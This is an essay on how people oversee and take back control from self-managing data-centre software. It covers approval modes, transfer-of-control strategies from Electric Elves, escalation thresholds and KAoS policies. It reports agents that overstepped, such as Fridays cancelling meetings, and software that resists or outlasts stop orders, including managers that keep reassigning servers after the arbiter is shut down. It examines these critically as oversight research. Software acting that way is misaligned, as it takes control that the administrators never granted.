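Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, tested for the trade-off with expert operators in a full-scope simulator and found none. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, defended the meta-analysis, which three of them had helped to write. They objected that the simulator study didn't measure routine performance and assessed situation awareness wrongly, and that the operators' own ratings supported the trade-off. Tao (2021) also studied automated emergency procedures for nuclear plants and found good performance and a lower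 workload but reduced situation awareness, so researchers disagree about awareness even within one industry.

Skraaning and Jamieson (2019), in *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle*, found that showing people what the automation was doing helped when it controlled single components. A further experiment, with automation that carried out procedures, failed to reproduce the benefit. An autonomic manager that plans and executes a repair resembles the second kind, so we can't assume that a good display solves the problem.

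### What carries over to data centres

Most participants in these experiments were students, with a few pilots, controllers, military personnel and nuclear operators, so applying the results to data centres takes some guesswork.

The loss of vigilance probably matters least, because the administrators whom Barrett and colleagues followed weren't watching screens to begin with.

How much the slow start matters in an emergency depends on how long the problem can wait. An aircraft crew has to keep the plane stable while it works out what is wrong. Bainbridge thought that operators could shut a plant down by hand if they had several minutes to find out what was happening, but that a failure that develops within seconds needs an automatic response. The shop had ten hours to deal with its full disk, so an administrator who spent 20 minutes getting oriented would lose almost nothing. *Designing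 Tools for System Administrators* (Velasquez, Weisband and Durcikova, 2008) cites a cost of up to $500,000 an hour when a large system is down, or up to about $167,000 for the same 20 minutes.

Loss of practice probably carries over best from pilots to administrators, because it depends on memory and both forget. Administrators' knowledge also goes out of date. A pilot who returns after a month will find much the same cockpit, while an administrator may find new software on half the servers. Many data centres already have somewhere to practise, though, like the replica on which Christine rehearsed, which was in effect a simulator.

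The blog post *AI and the ironies of automation* applies Bainbridge's argument to AI agents that do office work while a person monitors them and steps in when something goes wrong. It would also cover operations agents, which use language models to diagnose and repair running systems. But this is an argument by analogy, and experiments with administrators would be needed to confirm it.

### Who answers for the system's decisions?

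An administrator may understand less and less of what a system does and still have to answer for it. Velasquez and colleagues write that automated management tools offer administrators little comfort, because administrators often get the blame for a failure anyway.

In one survey, 125 administrators answered questions about the tool they used most. Accuracy and the ability to verify the outcome of earlier actions significantly predicted how highly they rated the tool's information. Reliability and credibility predicted how highly they rated the tool itself. Situation awareness predicted neither rating. That seems to contradict Barrett and colleagues, but the survey was about satisfaction with everyday tools, and people may not miss situation awareness until a system fails. It makes sense that administrators want to verify results they will have to explain to an employer.

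Fink and Frincke propose giving an autonomic system a digital identity separate from its supervisor's, because people suffer the consequences of the system's bad decisions. If the shop's autonomic manager rented more storage than its monthly limit allowed, the contract would carry the manager's own signature, and the administrator could show that the software had exceeded the limit.

That would help an investigator, but it wouldn't settle who was at fault. Suppose the manager stayed within its limit and rented storage that the shop didn't need. The software would have signed the contract, the finance department might have set the limit, and the administrator on duty might have been asleep. It seems unfair to blame the administrator, who neither made the decision nor had a chance to stop it. Employers who want administrators to answer for such decisions have to give them a way to learn of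 a decision in time and the power to prevent it.

Anderson, Hartswood and colleagues (2003), in *Making autonomic computing systems accountable*, asked how a system could account for its behaviour to the people who work with it. They concluded that the problem has no technological solution, and that designers must engage with users and learn at first hand what problems they face. Ruling out a technological solution goes rather far, since the ability to verify an action is a technical feature and administrators value it. But designers do need to know which explanations would be useful. An administrator who reads that the manager deleted 80 gigabytes of logs at 3:12 knows what happened, but may more urgently need to know whether it will delete more at 4:12.

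### Approval without understanding

In approval mode, the system acts only when someone agrees to its proposal. This does little to solve the problem of blame if that person can't judge the proposal.

Bainbridge describes a problem with asking people to check automated decisions. A company automates decisions because a computer can make them faster, using more factors and more exact criteria. A person therefore can't verify in real time that the computer is following its rules, and can only judge whether the result looks acceptable. If the company brought in the computer because human judgement wasn't good enough, it is now relying on that same judgement to catch the computer's errors. Bainbridge calls this an impossible task. For administrators, it may be worse than having no say, because the approval is recorded under their name.

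How much administrators lose by giving up control depends on the decision. If software asks an administrator to approve 200 changes to database settings in an hour, the administrator has 18 seconds for each and can do little more than click. Approval matters more when the software asks to delete a shop's old transaction logs. The software may forecast disk growth better than any person, but the administrator may know that the accountant has just asked for last year's orders.

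The administrator only needs to check the consequences, by looking at which files would be deleted and whether a usable copy exists, and doesn't have to repeat the forecast. Bainbridge similarly advises that software that guards against human error should usually check the effects of people's actions, because checking the steps assumes that there is only one right way to do the job.

Lisanne Bainbridge writes in "Ironies of Automation" that when people must follow a computer's decisions in detail, the computer has to use methods and work at a pace they can follow, even if this isn't the most efficient way. If administrators are to approve decisions meaningfully, the company therefore loses some of the speed it bought the automation for.

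Stopping a system takes less understanding than approving its plans. An administrator who sees orders failing can suspend the autonomic manager without knowing what it did wrong, but then has to run the storage by hand, which takes practice. Bainbridge knew of an automated plant where the operators kept their skills by switching the process to manual on the night shift when management was absent.

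## When should a self-managing system act, ask or hand over?

Approval mode fixes in advance which decisions go to a person. But the best arrangement may depend on changing conditions, such as whether the administrator is awake and how fast the damage is growing. Scerri and colleagues worked out how a system could choose case by case, after a cruder method failed in their own office.

### Why a single handover fails

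The assistants in Electric Elves, each named Friday, managed meetings rather than servers. The hardest thing they regularly had to decide was whether a user would get to a meeting on time. The user usually knew, but asking was disruptive, and the user might not reply while colleagues waited in the meeting room.

In the first version, each Friday learned from its user. Whenever a decision came up, it recorded a dozen facts about the situation, asked the user what to do, and asked whether it should make such decisions alone in future. It used the answers to build rules for choosing an action and for choosing who decides. If the rules gave a decision to the user, Friday waited indefinitely for an answer, which kept everyone at the meeting waiting too. The researchers therefore made Friday act if the user hadn't answered within five minutes.

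This helped, but some dramatic failures followed. Milind Tambe's Friday cancelled a meeting with the division director and volunteered him for a presentation he didn't want to give. David Pynadath's Friday cancelled the group's weekly research meeting when the five minutes ran out. Another Friday postponed the same meeting almost 50 times, by five minutes each time.

Earlier researchers had proposed reasons for a system to give up a decision, such as high uncertainty, possible harm or a lack of ability. Scerri and colleagues object that these methods commit the system to a single choice, either to act or to hand over and wait. That choice fails if the system hands over to someone who doesn't answer, or acts when it isn't good enough to decide. The methods also ignore the harm a delay does to everyone else.

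Their alternative is the transfer-of-control strategy, a sequence of steps that can each have a time limit. Under H(5)A, a human has five minutes to decide before the decision returns to the agent. The agent cancelled the weekly meeting under this same rule, so it also has to choose the right sequence and times for each case. For the weekly meeting, it could have asked, postponed the meeting by 15 minutes, asked again, and only then decided.

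### What a strategy is worth

To compare strategies, the agent calculates the expected utility of each, which is the average benefit minus the average cost. Suppose it gives the decision to a human and takes it back after T minutes. The expected utility is

EU = ∫₀ᵀ P(t) [EQₕ(t) − W(t)] dt + S(T) [EQₐ(T) − W(T)].

EQₕ(t) is the expected quality of the human's decision at time t, and EQₐ(t) is the same for the agent's decision. Both depend on how likely a mistake is and how much harm it would do. P(t) is the probability density of a reply at time t, and S(T) is the probability that no reply has come by time T. W(t) is the harm done by having no decision until time t. It never falls, and it stops growing at a deadline.

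The integral covers every moment at which the human might reply, and the other term covers the case in which the human does not reply by time T. If T is zero, the agent acts at once. If T is infinite, the formula describes the single, irrevocable handover that the researchers rejected.

Buying time adds two quantities: v, the amount of time gained, and c, its price. If the agent buys time at time Δ, a decision at a later time t is worth

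EQ(t) − W(Δ) − [W(t − v) − W(Δ − v)] − c.

For example, suppose a meeting that starts t minutes late does t²/10 units of harm, so that long delays are much worse than short ones. Without a postponement, a decision 20 minutes after the scheduled start would mean 40 units of harm. If Friday acts when the meeting is 10 minutes late and moves the start to 15 minutes after the original time, the delay has already done 10 units of harm. No more accrues until the new starting time, and a decision 5 minutes after that adds 2.5. Postponing avoids 27.5 units of harm, so it is worthwhile if rescheduling annoys people by less than that.

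Scerri and colleagues prove that no strategy is best in every situation. If waiting does almost no harm, the agent should give the decision to whoever makes it best. If the harm grows quickly, it should give that person a short time to answer and then act. They also simulated random groups of 3 to 25 possible decision-makers, and in 70 percent of cases the best strategy had more than one step.

The working system used a Markov decision process, a model that lists the possible situations, the actions available in each, the probabilities of what happens next, and the rewards. A standard algorithm then finds the best action for every situation. The model of a single meeting had 2,800 situations, which differed in details such as the time and the user's location. It gave a fourth postponement an infinite penalty.

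### Electric Elves in daily use

Ten people used the new version heavily between June and December 2000, and their assistants monitored nearly 700 meetings. Most users had about half of their meetings postponed or cancelled. The assistants usually made at least half of these changes alone, and people made the rest. The group also used auctions to choose speakers for seven research presentations. The software picked five of the speakers, and people picked the other two in unusual circumstances, such as a visitor's first talk.

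None of the earlier failures recurred. Tambe, Pynadath and Scerri say the remaining mistakes were mostly minor, such as asking a user a few minutes too early. The trial shows that an office could work with the method for half a year. But the researchers were among the users themselves, and they don't report how often an assistant decided wrongly, so the trial gives no error rate to apply elsewhere.

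Some users started arriving a minute or two early so that their Friday wouldn't mark them as late and postpone the meeting. Others felt they had less privacy because the system tracked their location and posted it on a web page. In *Electric Elves*, Tambe, Bowring and colleagues (2008) later drew lessons from the project about privacy and social norms as well as adjustable autonomy.

By the model's estimates, the best choice depended on the situation. For a user in the office before a small meeting, asking and then deciding scored 41.9, compared with 14.8 for deciding at once. For a user away from the department before a large meeting, both scored 14.6, so asking gained nothing. Asking and waiting forever had a negative score in all six situations the researchers compared.

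The auctions were so alike that the researchers replaced the elaborate Markov decision process with three lines of code, which closed past auctions at nearly the same times.

When the researchers varied the penalty for keeping colleagues waiting, Friday asked most often when the penalty was intermediate. It asked less when the penalty was low because its own decisions were good enough, and less when the penalty was high because it couldn't risk getting no reply, so it acted alone even though its decisions were poor. A data centre that adopted this method might therefore find that its software asks least often in the most urgent emergencies. That may still be the right policy, but it makes the quality of the software's own decisions very important.

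The model makes two simplifications that matter more for servers than for meetings. It treats each decision separately, but an outage can produce dozens at once, and a person who receives many questions is less likely to answer any of them promptly. It also leaves out reversible actions. When a change can be undone, an autonomic manager might do better to make it immediately and let the administrator reverse it.

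### How long should a manager wait for an administrator?

Suppose the shop's orders database has stalled, and the shop loses $4 in sales every minute. The autonomic manager has found a possible repair, but a wrong repair costs $800. The manager gets 5 percent of familiar faults wrong, so its expected loss from acting, *a*, is $40. It gets 7.5 percent of less familiar faults wrong, which makes *a* $60, and 20 percent of strange faults wrong, which makes *a* $160. The administrator is wrong 1 percent of the time, for an expected loss of $8.

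The manager can act now, or page the administrator and act after T minutes if there is no reply. The administrator never sees 10 percent of pages. For the others, replies take 10 minutes on average and follow an exponential distribution, so a reply is equally likely in the next minute however long the manager has already waited. Let q = e^(−T/10), the probability that an administrator who has seen the page still hasn't replied after T minutes. The expected loss is

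L(T) = 0.9[48(1 − q) + *a*q] + 0.1(4T + *a*).

If the administrator sees the page, the expected waiting cost is 40(1 − q). The administrator makes the decision with probability 1 − q, which adds 8(1 − q) and brings the sum to 48(1 − q). With probability q, the manager acts instead, at a cost of *a*. If the administrator never sees the page, the manager waits the full T minutes and then acts.

| Rule | Familiar fault (*a* = 40) | Less familiar fault (*a* = 60) | Strange fault (*a* = 160) |
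|---|---|---|---|
| Act at once | **40** | 60 | 160 |
| Page, then act after 10 minutes | 48.6 | **57.2** | 100.3 |
| Page, then act after 32 minutes | 59.7 | 62.4 | **76.1** |

No fixed rule suits all three faults. A manager that always acts at once does best on the familiar fault but loses more than twice as much as necessary on the strange one. A manager that always waits 32 minutes handles the strange fault well but loses about $20 more than necessary on the familiar one.

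The manager should wait for a reply only while another minute is worth more than the $4 it costs. If the administrator has seen the page, each minute has roughly a 10 percent chance of bringing a reply that saves *a* − 8. That chance is worth $3.20 for the familiar fault, so the manager shouldn't ask at all. For the strange fault, it is worth about $15. But the longer the administrator takes to reply, the more likely it is that they never saw the page. That probability is 23 percent after 10 minutes and 73 percent after 32, when waiting any longer stops being worthwhile.

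If the administrator saw every page, a time limit would make no sense in this example. The manager would act at once if *a* were below 48 and otherwise wait as long as it took. Scerri and colleagues prove that an agent that has handed over a decision should never take it back when the chance of a reply stays constant and each further minute of waiting does no more harm than the last. A company that sets a time limit on approvals is therefore assuming, often reasonably, that some requests will be missed or that each further minute of delay does more harm.

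Slow replies can remove most of the benefit of asking. If the administrator took 30 minutes on average to reply instead of 10, the best plan for the strange fault would be to wait about 26 minutes, with an expected loss of about $154, compared with $160 for acting at once.

All these results assume that the manager has the right value of *a*. Suppose it mistakes an unfamiliar fault for a familiar one and estimates *a* at 40 when the true value is 160. Following the formula, it acts at once, and its expected loss is $160 instead of $76. If it makes the opposite mistake and estimates *a* at 160 when the true value is 40, it waits 32 minutes, and its expected loss rises from $40 to about $60. With these numbers, overconfidence costs about four times as much as excessive caution. A better formula for the waiting time wouldn't help, because the error is in the estimate of *a*.

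### How could a system estimate its own competence?

*Act or Escalate?* (2026) studies this problem in agents built on language models, which either act on their own predictions or pass the decision to a person. If handing over costs c and a wrong action costs w, an agent that is right with probability p should act only when p is at least 1 − c/w. In the shop's case, if the administrator saw every page, asking would cost $48 and a mistake $800, so the manager should act only if it is at least 94 percent likely to be right. This agrees with the example, in which it acts when it is right 95 percent of the time and asks when it is right 92.5 percent of the time. However, the rule doesn't account for time, so it doesn't cover what to do if nobody answers.

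The rule minimizes expected cost only if the agent's estimate of p is accurate. *Act or Escalate?* tests the estimate and the threshold separately. The experimenters first give the agent no information about its accuracy and infer what accuracy it assumes from how often it escalates. They then vary the accuracy and look for the level at which the agent escalates half the time, which should be 95 percent if a mistake costs 20 times as much as a person's help. Separating the two is useful because an agent that overrates itself needs better evidence about its accuracy, while an agent with the wrong threshold needs better information about costs.

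A system could estimate its accuracy from its past repairs, but a short record is weak evidence. A manager that is wrong one time in five still has about an 11 percent chance of making ten correct repairs in a row. Showing with 95 percent confidence that its error rate is below 5 percent would take 59 correct repairs in a row. Many faults, especially unusual ones, never happen 59 times on the same system. Pooling records from many companies would provide more data, but their systems may differ in ways that matter.

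A manager's confidence also needs to be accurate for different kinds of fault, not only on average. Mirsky, Sreedharan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* that expressing confidence is different from being able to tell one's correct judgements from one's mistakes. If a manager is right 90 percent of the time and always reports 90 percent confidence, its reports are accurate on average but don't help anyone decide which faults to hand over. It needs to report, for example, 99 percent for the faults it diagnoses reliably and 60 percent for the ones it doesn't.

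*LLM Performance Predictors* (2026) tries to make such distinctions in content moderation, where language models decide whether posts break a platform's rules. It trains a separate model to predict whether each decision is correct, using evidence such as the language model's stated confidence and signs that the case is inconclusive, that information is missing, or that the rules don't cover the situation. Whether a decision goes to a human reviewer depends on this prediction, the cost of a review, and the harm from an undetected mistake.

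An autonomic manager could use similar evidence, such as conflicting sensor readings or a policy that doesn't mention the fault, with its own confidence as only one clue among several. But its decisions may be harder to check than those of a moderation model, because moderators can review thousands of posts and find out whether the model was right. After a server repair, it may be unclear whether the repair worked or the fault went away by itself, and nobody learns what the other repairs would have done.

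A system can also revise its estimate while it works. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* lets a junior AI agent pass a task to a more capable one. The junior agent keeps an estimate, b, of its chance of success, and *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) has it hand over when

b < s − g/m + nk/m.

Here s is the probability that the senior agent succeeds, g is the penalty for handing over, m is the penalty for a mistake, n is the number of steps left, and k is the penalty for each step. Suppose the senior agent succeeds 95 percent of the time, and the penalties are 5 for handing over, 100 for a mistake and 0.5 for each step. With ten steps left, the junior agent should hand over if its chance of success is below 95 percent. With no steps left, that threshold falls to 90 percent, because continuing no longer adds step penalties.

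This rule compares handing over now with never handing over. It ignores the option of first taking another step to learn more, which could matter in diagnosing a server, where a single log file may be enough to identify the fault. The rule also depends on b, so an overconfident junior agent would still hand over too late.

### When is it worth involving a person?

The right choice also depends on the person. *Reasoning about Human Participation in Self-Adaptive Systems* (Cámara, Moreno and Garlan, 2015) models the choice between an automatic repair and one by a human operator. Its example is software that collects sensor data from renewable energy plants. When new devices join the network and the existing machines are full, the software needs another machine to poll the new devices. It can activate one itself, which adds capacity for 80 requests per second. An operator works more slowly but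 can also redistribute the old devices, which raises the gain to 150 at the same running cost.

The model describes the operator by opportunity, willingness and capability. Opportunity means that the operator is on site and not busy. Willingness falls as stress rises, and capability depends on training. The operator's chance of success is willingness multiplied by capability. On a stress scale from 0 to 10 and a training scale from 0 to 1, an operator with stress of 2 and training of 0.7 has a willingness of 0.8 and a capability of 0.7, which gives a 56 percent chance of success.

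The combined plan sends the operator a text message and waits 50 seconds. If the new devices still have no machine, the software activates one itself. In Scerri and colleagues' notation this is an HA strategy, although here the person carries out a repair rather than choosing it.

Cámara and colleagues calculated how well each plan would perform for different combinations of stress and training. The plan with the operator was better in about 45 percent of these combinations. It was never better when training was below 0.4, however calm the operator was. The average score was 112.75 for full automation, 114.66 for always asking the operator, and 118.17 for choosing the better plan in each case.

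The reported improvement over full automation is 7.94 percent, but that figure compares the better plan with the worse one in each case. On the reported averages, choosing case by case beats full automation by 4.8 percent and beats always asking by 3.1 percent. These gains are modest and come from a calculation, with no experiments on people. The 45 percent is a share of the combinations in the model, so a real system shouldn't necessarily call someone 45 percent of the time.

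The model also needs information that a company may not have. A manager can look up whether an administrator is on duty and has passed a training course, but it can't easily find out how stressed the administrator is. Measuring stress would also raise the privacy problems that Electric Elves users complained about. Past response times might be a good enough substitute, since companies usually record when they send a page and when someone acknowledges it.

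Some of the same researchers later studied what the person needs besides a request. *Reasoning about When to Provide Explanation for Human-in-the-loop Self-Adaptive Systems* (Cámara, Moreno and Garlan, 2020) is about when a system should explain itself to an operator. *Hey! Preparing Humans to do Tasks in Self-adaptive Systems* (Li, Cámara and colleagues, 2021) is about how to prepare people for a task before they have to do it. Preparation could shorten the slow start that follows a sudden handover. For instance, if the shop's disk will be full in ten hours, the manager could warn the administrator long before it needs a decision.

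Mirsky and colleagues apply transfer-of-control strategies to today's AI agents, which may also have to wait, interrupt someone or refuse a task. They propose extending the models to cover uncertain results, permissions, people's availability and whether an action is reversible, which Scerri and colleagues had left for future work. They also warn that repeatedly asking people for approval burdens them, and that a handover achieves little if the recipient lacks the time, background or expertise to decide. In the shop example, an administrator in that position would have an expected error cost above $8. If that cost were $40, a manager facing the less familiar fault should act at once, because even a certain reply would save only $20, while the ten-minute wait would cost $40.

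Some conditions for involving a person don't require the system to judge itself. *A Decoupled Human-in-the-Loop System for Controlled Autonomy in Agentic Workflows* (2026) proposes explicit conditions for involving someone, and rules for whom to ask, what to ask for and through which channel. A rule that every deletion from the orders database needs approval works equally well whether the manager estimates its accuracy at 80 percent or 99. It will also produce some unnecessary requests, because it applies to easy deletions too.

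Electric Elves calculated the best strategy among those that its users' fixed rules allowed. One such rule stopped an assistant from acting alone five minutes before a meeting. Ten such rules together eliminated 1,180 of 2,760 possible situations but still left many strategies to choose from. No single user was able or willing to write all ten. In the shop example, one rule might be enough to prevent the worst result. The administrator could require the manager to page someone and wait 32 minutes before trying any repair it had never used on that database. A manager that mistook a strange fault for a familiar one would then have an expected loss of about $76 instead of $160.

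## How do people and software agents grant and withdraw control?

The rule that the shop's manager must wait 32 minutes before trying an unfamiliar repair is a policy. If a programmer built it into the manager, every later change would also need a programmer. The administrator can add the rule on Friday and remove it on Monday if the manager reads its policies while it runs.

Jung, Bradshaw and colleagues (2004), in *An Ontology-Based Representation for Policy-Governed Adjustable Autonomy*, describe KAoS, a system from the Institute for Human and Machine Cognition. It stores policies for software agents and people, checks them for conflicts and enforces them. Its uses ranged from coalition warfare to space projects. KAoS can restrict a program without changing its code or relying on the program to follow the policies, so it offers some protection even against badly written or malicious programs.

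An authorization determines what an agent may do, and an obligation determines what it must do. Each can be positive or negative. The examples below concern a failover manager, an autonomic manager that moves work to a standby server when the main server fails.

| Type of policy | Effect | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Positive authorization | Permits an action | The failover manager may restart the orders database |
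| Negative authorization | Forbids an action | It may not restart the database during the evening sales peak |
| Positive obligation | Requires an action | It must page an administrator after every restart |
| Negative obligation | Waives a requirement | It need not page anyone about the test database |

Under the last policy, the manager may still page someone about the test database, but it no longer has to. Policies can also include conditions, a priority and a reason. Adding a policy to KAoS usually took less than 340 milliseconds on an ordinary computer of the time, which was fast enough to change permissions in a running system.

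### Four things to adjust

What an agent does depends on more than its permissions. Jung and colleagues start from the actions that are possible in the current circumstances and define

available actions = possible actions ∩ permitted actions,

where ∩ picks out the actions that belong to both sets. To carry out an available action, the agent must also be capable of it, alone or with help. Capability combines the agent's own knowledge and skills with the resources it can draw on. Obligations tie up some of those resources, so they reduce what else the agent can do.

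An administrator can therefore adjust permissions, obligations, possibilities or capabilities. If the failover manager can't get the orders database working after a crash, it may need permission to restart the whole server. If an obligation is slowing the repair, such as copying the database to another site every hour, the administrator could waive it for the night to free network capacity. If the shop has only one working server, failover is impossible until someone connects another. And if the manager isn't capable of diagnosing the fault, the administrator could give it a diagnostic program or a second manager to help.

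The same four adjustments can take freedom away. Unplugging the standby server's network cable makes failover impossible, even for a manager that ignores every policy. But it also stops the standby from receiving new orders, so its copy of the database goes out of date. Withdrawing permission is more precise, but it works only if something enforces the ban.

Jung and colleagues also want to limit an agent's permissions to what it can probably achieve. Under that rule, the shop wouldn't let a manager delete old files if the manager couldn't recognize the tax records among them.

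### A program that changes the policies

*Toward Trustworthy Adjustable Autonomy in KAoS* (Bradshaw, Jung and colleagues, 2004) and *Kaa* (2005) describe Kaa, short for "KAoS adjustable autonomy", a component that can change policies itself so that an administrator doesn't have to make every adjustment by hand. Jung and colleagues planned to base these adjustments on logical inference and decision theory, which weighs the possible results of each choice by their probability.

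In Electric Elves, the agent responsible for a decision determined whether to pass it on. A component like Kaa can instead change the conditions under which the agent works. Suppose the orders database fails at three in the morning, the failover manager needs approval to switch servers, and the administrator doesn't answer. Kaa might permit the failover manager to switch servers once, bring in a second administrator, or waive the hourly copy so that the main server recovers sooner.

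A program that can grant permissions needs limits of its own. KAoS treats changing a policy as an action, so its policies can also govern who may change policies. The administrator could let Kaa approve single restarts but forbid it from changing any policy about deleting orders.

Kaa also depends on good estimates. If it overrates the failover manager, it will give that manager too much freedom and could make the same mistake with every other manager it oversees. Considering more options also takes more computation, which Jung and colleagues give as a reason to forbid or require some actions in advance.

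### Rules, goals and utility functions

Autonomic managers also need instructions about what to achieve, and the form of those instructions determines how much discretion the managers have. *An Architectural Approach to Autonomic Computing* (White, Hanson and colleagues) distinguishes three forms. *An Artificial Intelligence Perspective on Autonomic Computing Policies* (Kephart and Walsh, 2004) describes policies in terms borrowed from artificial intelligence.

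An action policy is a rule, such as "if the response time exceeds 2 seconds, increase the processor share by 5 percent", that leaves the manager almost no discretion. A goal policy might require a response time of at most 2 seconds and let the manager choose the method. The manager then needs a model of the system to work out what to do. The person who sets the goal doesn't need to know how the system works inside.

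A utility function gives a value to each possible state, and the manager looks for the state with the highest value. For example, the shop might value a fast website by the sales it brings in each hour and subtract $15 for every server. At night, search engine crawlers keep the servers as busy as they are during the day, but sales fall to a fifth of their daytime level.

| Servers | Response time | Daytime sales | Server cost | Daytime balance | Night balance |
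|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No service | $0 | $0 | $0 | **$0** |
| 1 | 3 seconds | $10 | $15 | −$5 | −$13 |
| 2 | 1.5 seconds | $40 | $30 | **$10** | −$22 |
| 3 | 0.9 seconds | $50 | $45 | $5 | −$35 |

The manager would run two or three servers at all hours with the 2-second goal, but with the utility function it runs two by day and none at night, because every other arrangement loses money. This closes the shop at night, which the owner may not have intended. A utility function lets the manager choose the goal as well as the method, so leaving out a value, such as the annoyance of customers who find the shop closed, can change the manager's behaviour completely.

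The form of a policy also affects how easily an administrator can take a decision back from the system. Deleting a rule stops one known action, but changing a number in a utility function may alter dozens of decisions, some of them unexpectedly. Adding a negative authorization, such as a ban on running fewer than one server, is simpler than changing the function. KAoS suits this purpose because Jung and colleagues designed it to constrain what agents do and left the planning to the agents.

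### Managers that manage managers

Programs also grant control to other programs. *Dynamic Collaboration in Autonomic Computing* (Chess, Kephart and colleagues, 2005) describes two commercial IBM programs that work at different levels of a data centre. The lower one, a node group manager, spreads requests among a group of similar servers and decides which programs run where. The upper one, a provisioning manager, moves servers between groups, which can take a long time.

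Only the provisioning manager can compare the needs of all the groups in the data centre, so it keeps the decision about how many servers each group gets. When it gives a group a server, it also hands over the decisions about how to use that server, because only the node group manager tracks the traffic within the group from moment to moment.

The provisioning manager bases that decision on estimates from the managers below it. For each number of servers a group might receive, the group's manager estimates the probability that the group will break its service agreement, which sets the performance it must deliver. If one more server would cut that risk from 40 to 10 percent for the shop's website and from 12 to 8 percent for a payroll system, the website should get the server. The provisioning manager doesn't need to know how the other managers calculate their estimates, but it will allocate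 servers badly if an estimate is exaggerated.

Delegation can make it harder for a person to take control back. In Unity, an IBM prototype that Chess and colleagues describe, a program called the arbiter allocated servers to applications. The researchers later changed Unity so that the applications' own managers could divide up the servers when the arbiter wasn't working. This made the system more robust. But if an administrator shut down the arbiter to freeze the allocation, the managers would keep reassigning servers.

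### Who has the final say?

Several managers may have authority over one server. Chess and colleagues expect a data centre to have separate managers for performance, availability and security, with competing aims. For example, a second copy of the orders database protects the shop against a failure but uses a machine that could have served customers. The designers of a conventional system settle such conflicts in advance, but in an autonomic system the managers and their tasks can change, so the software has to settle them while it runs.

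White and colleagues leave it to a resource, such as a server, to resolve conflicting requests from different managers, with help from other elements if necessary. The server treats a request as a command only if the sender has enough authority. That authority can be partial, so one manager might be able to replace any policy while another can only change what the server monitors and reports.

Limits on authority also reduce the damage a mistake can do. Chess and colleagues imagine a faulty manager that is supposed to prepare a few machines for maintenance but instead sends a shutdown command to everything in the data centre. Machines outside its authority would ignore the command. Unity had no significant security between its components, so it didn't test this protection.

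KAoS looks for conflicts from outside the resource by comparing policies that overlap. Two policies conflict if one permits what the other forbids, or if one requires what the other waives or forbids. In 2004 KAoS ranked conflicting policies by priority number and date, favouring higher numbers and more recent changes. If the ranking didn't resolve a conflict, KAoS referred it to an administrator, who could remove a policy, change the priorities or narrow a policy until the overlap disappeared. For example, the administrator could narrow a permission to delete logs on all servers so that it excluded the server with the orders.

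When two conflicting policies have equal priority, KAoS enforces the newer one, but a policy's date is a poor basis for choosing between them. If an administrator bans restarts at 1:50 and the security manager orders a restart at 2:10 for a security update, the server restarts while the administrator is working on it. Jung and colleagues hoped to let KAoS consider the authority of whoever issued each policy.

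Some combinations of policies are harmful even though the policies don't contradict each other. One policy might bar the failover manager from using servers in the shop's building because of electrical work, while another bars it from using servers anywhere else to protect customers' data. The manager then has nowhere to move the database. Jung and colleagues wanted KAoS to warn administrators about such cases in future.

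Managers can also negotiate over policies. In the design by White and colleagues, a resource that is given a policy that would make it break an existing agreement must either refuse or propose a different policy. For instance, the storage array that had reserved space for the payroll system could offer the shop the remaining space.

Refusal is dangerous when an administrator wants to stop a manager that is doing damage. The failover manager may have promised the website a working database at all times, and obeying an order to stop switching servers could break that promise. White and colleagues require a resource both to keep its promises and to obey anyone with enough authority, and here the manager may be unable to do both. They add that the sender of an instruction may expect, but not assume, that the recipient will follow it. An order to stop therefore shouldn't be open to negotiation,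 and something other than the manager should enforce it, as KAoS does.

Chess and colleagues suggest avoiding some of these refusals by having every resource support queries about hypothetical changes, such as what would happen if someone shut it down. In 2005 they knew of no standard for such queries.

### People as managed elements

When software needs human input, it has to find the right person and get an answer. *&lt;username&gt;, I Need You!*, a 2005 position paper by Kaminski, Agrawal and colleagues, proposes that an autonomic system treat people as managed elements. The system would keep a model of each person's skills, role, working relationships and how to reach them. It would then monitor people's responses, analyse them, plan its next message and send it, using the same loop it uses to manage a server.

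The four kinds of self-management would apply here too. The system would configure itself by collecting contact details, optimize the number of messages to keep people informed without constantly interrupting them, recover when someone leaves the company, and protect itself against malicious or incompetent users. A person who received a request could answer it within the same email or chat, or forward it to a colleague, and the system would learn whom to ask next time.

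The system would also learn from approved repairs, because an administrator could extend an approval to similar cases and so create a new policy from a concrete example. This seems easier than writing a policy from scratch, and it grants control in small steps. Kaminski and colleagues admit that the collection of policies could soon become inconsistent and unmanageable. They want every message about a policy to include a way to change, restrict or cancel the policy.

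Their treatment of silence is riskier. The system would treat an unanswered notification as approval, and if a question went unanswered, it would decide for itself. In the shop, where the administrator never sees one page in ten, silence often means the phone is off. Treating it as consent gives the system control that nobody knowingly granted. This may be acceptable for adding disk space, but the shop should require an explicit answer before anything deletes orders. Kaminski and colleagues had not yet built or tested the system, but they planned prototypes and user studies.

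### Taking a database back for maintenance

Withdrawing control from a running manager takes more than changing a setting. In an invented example, a shop's orders database runs on server A, and server B holds a copy that receives each new order a little later. If A doesn't respond for 30 seconds, a failover manager switches the shop's website to B. On Tuesday night an administrator wants to upgrade A, which involves three restarts of about two minutes each, and would rather have a few customers wait than switch servers.

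At 1:50 the administrator forbids the manager to switch servers and gives the ban a higher priority than the manager's standing permission to switch. The administrator also waives the manager's obligation to restore service within a minute, since otherwise one policy would require a switch that the other forbids. Without the ban, the first restart would trigger a switch to B. When A came back, the warehouse software might still send its changes to A while the website sent new orders to B, and someone would have to reconcile the two databases by hand.

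The ban covers only new actions, and the manager may have begun a switch at 1:49. The administrator has to check whether a switch is in progress, then either let it finish or cancel it and restore the earlier arrangement. If nobody checks, the website may move to B just as work on A begins. Killing the manager's process halfway through a switch might leave neither server accepting orders. It also helps to impose the ban before stopping anything, because otherwise the manager could start another switch in between.

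Other managers also need to be notified. Otherwise, the website's capacity manager might detect that orders are slowing down and add web servers, which would not help while the database is restarting. A monitoring program could also mistake a paused manager for a broken one. In Unity, a monitoring program reported when a copy of the policy store stopped responding, and another program replaced that copy. A similar program could replace the silent failover manager with a new one. If the ban named only the old manager, the new one would switch to B at the next restart. KAoS can apply a policy to a whole class of agents, which would include the replacement.

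The administrator also needs the information the manager has. For example, a slow network may have left B 20 minutes behind A, and the manager may have been waiting for it to catch up. If the upgrade fails and the administrator switches to B without knowing this, the shop loses 20 minutes of orders, or 60 orders at three a minute.

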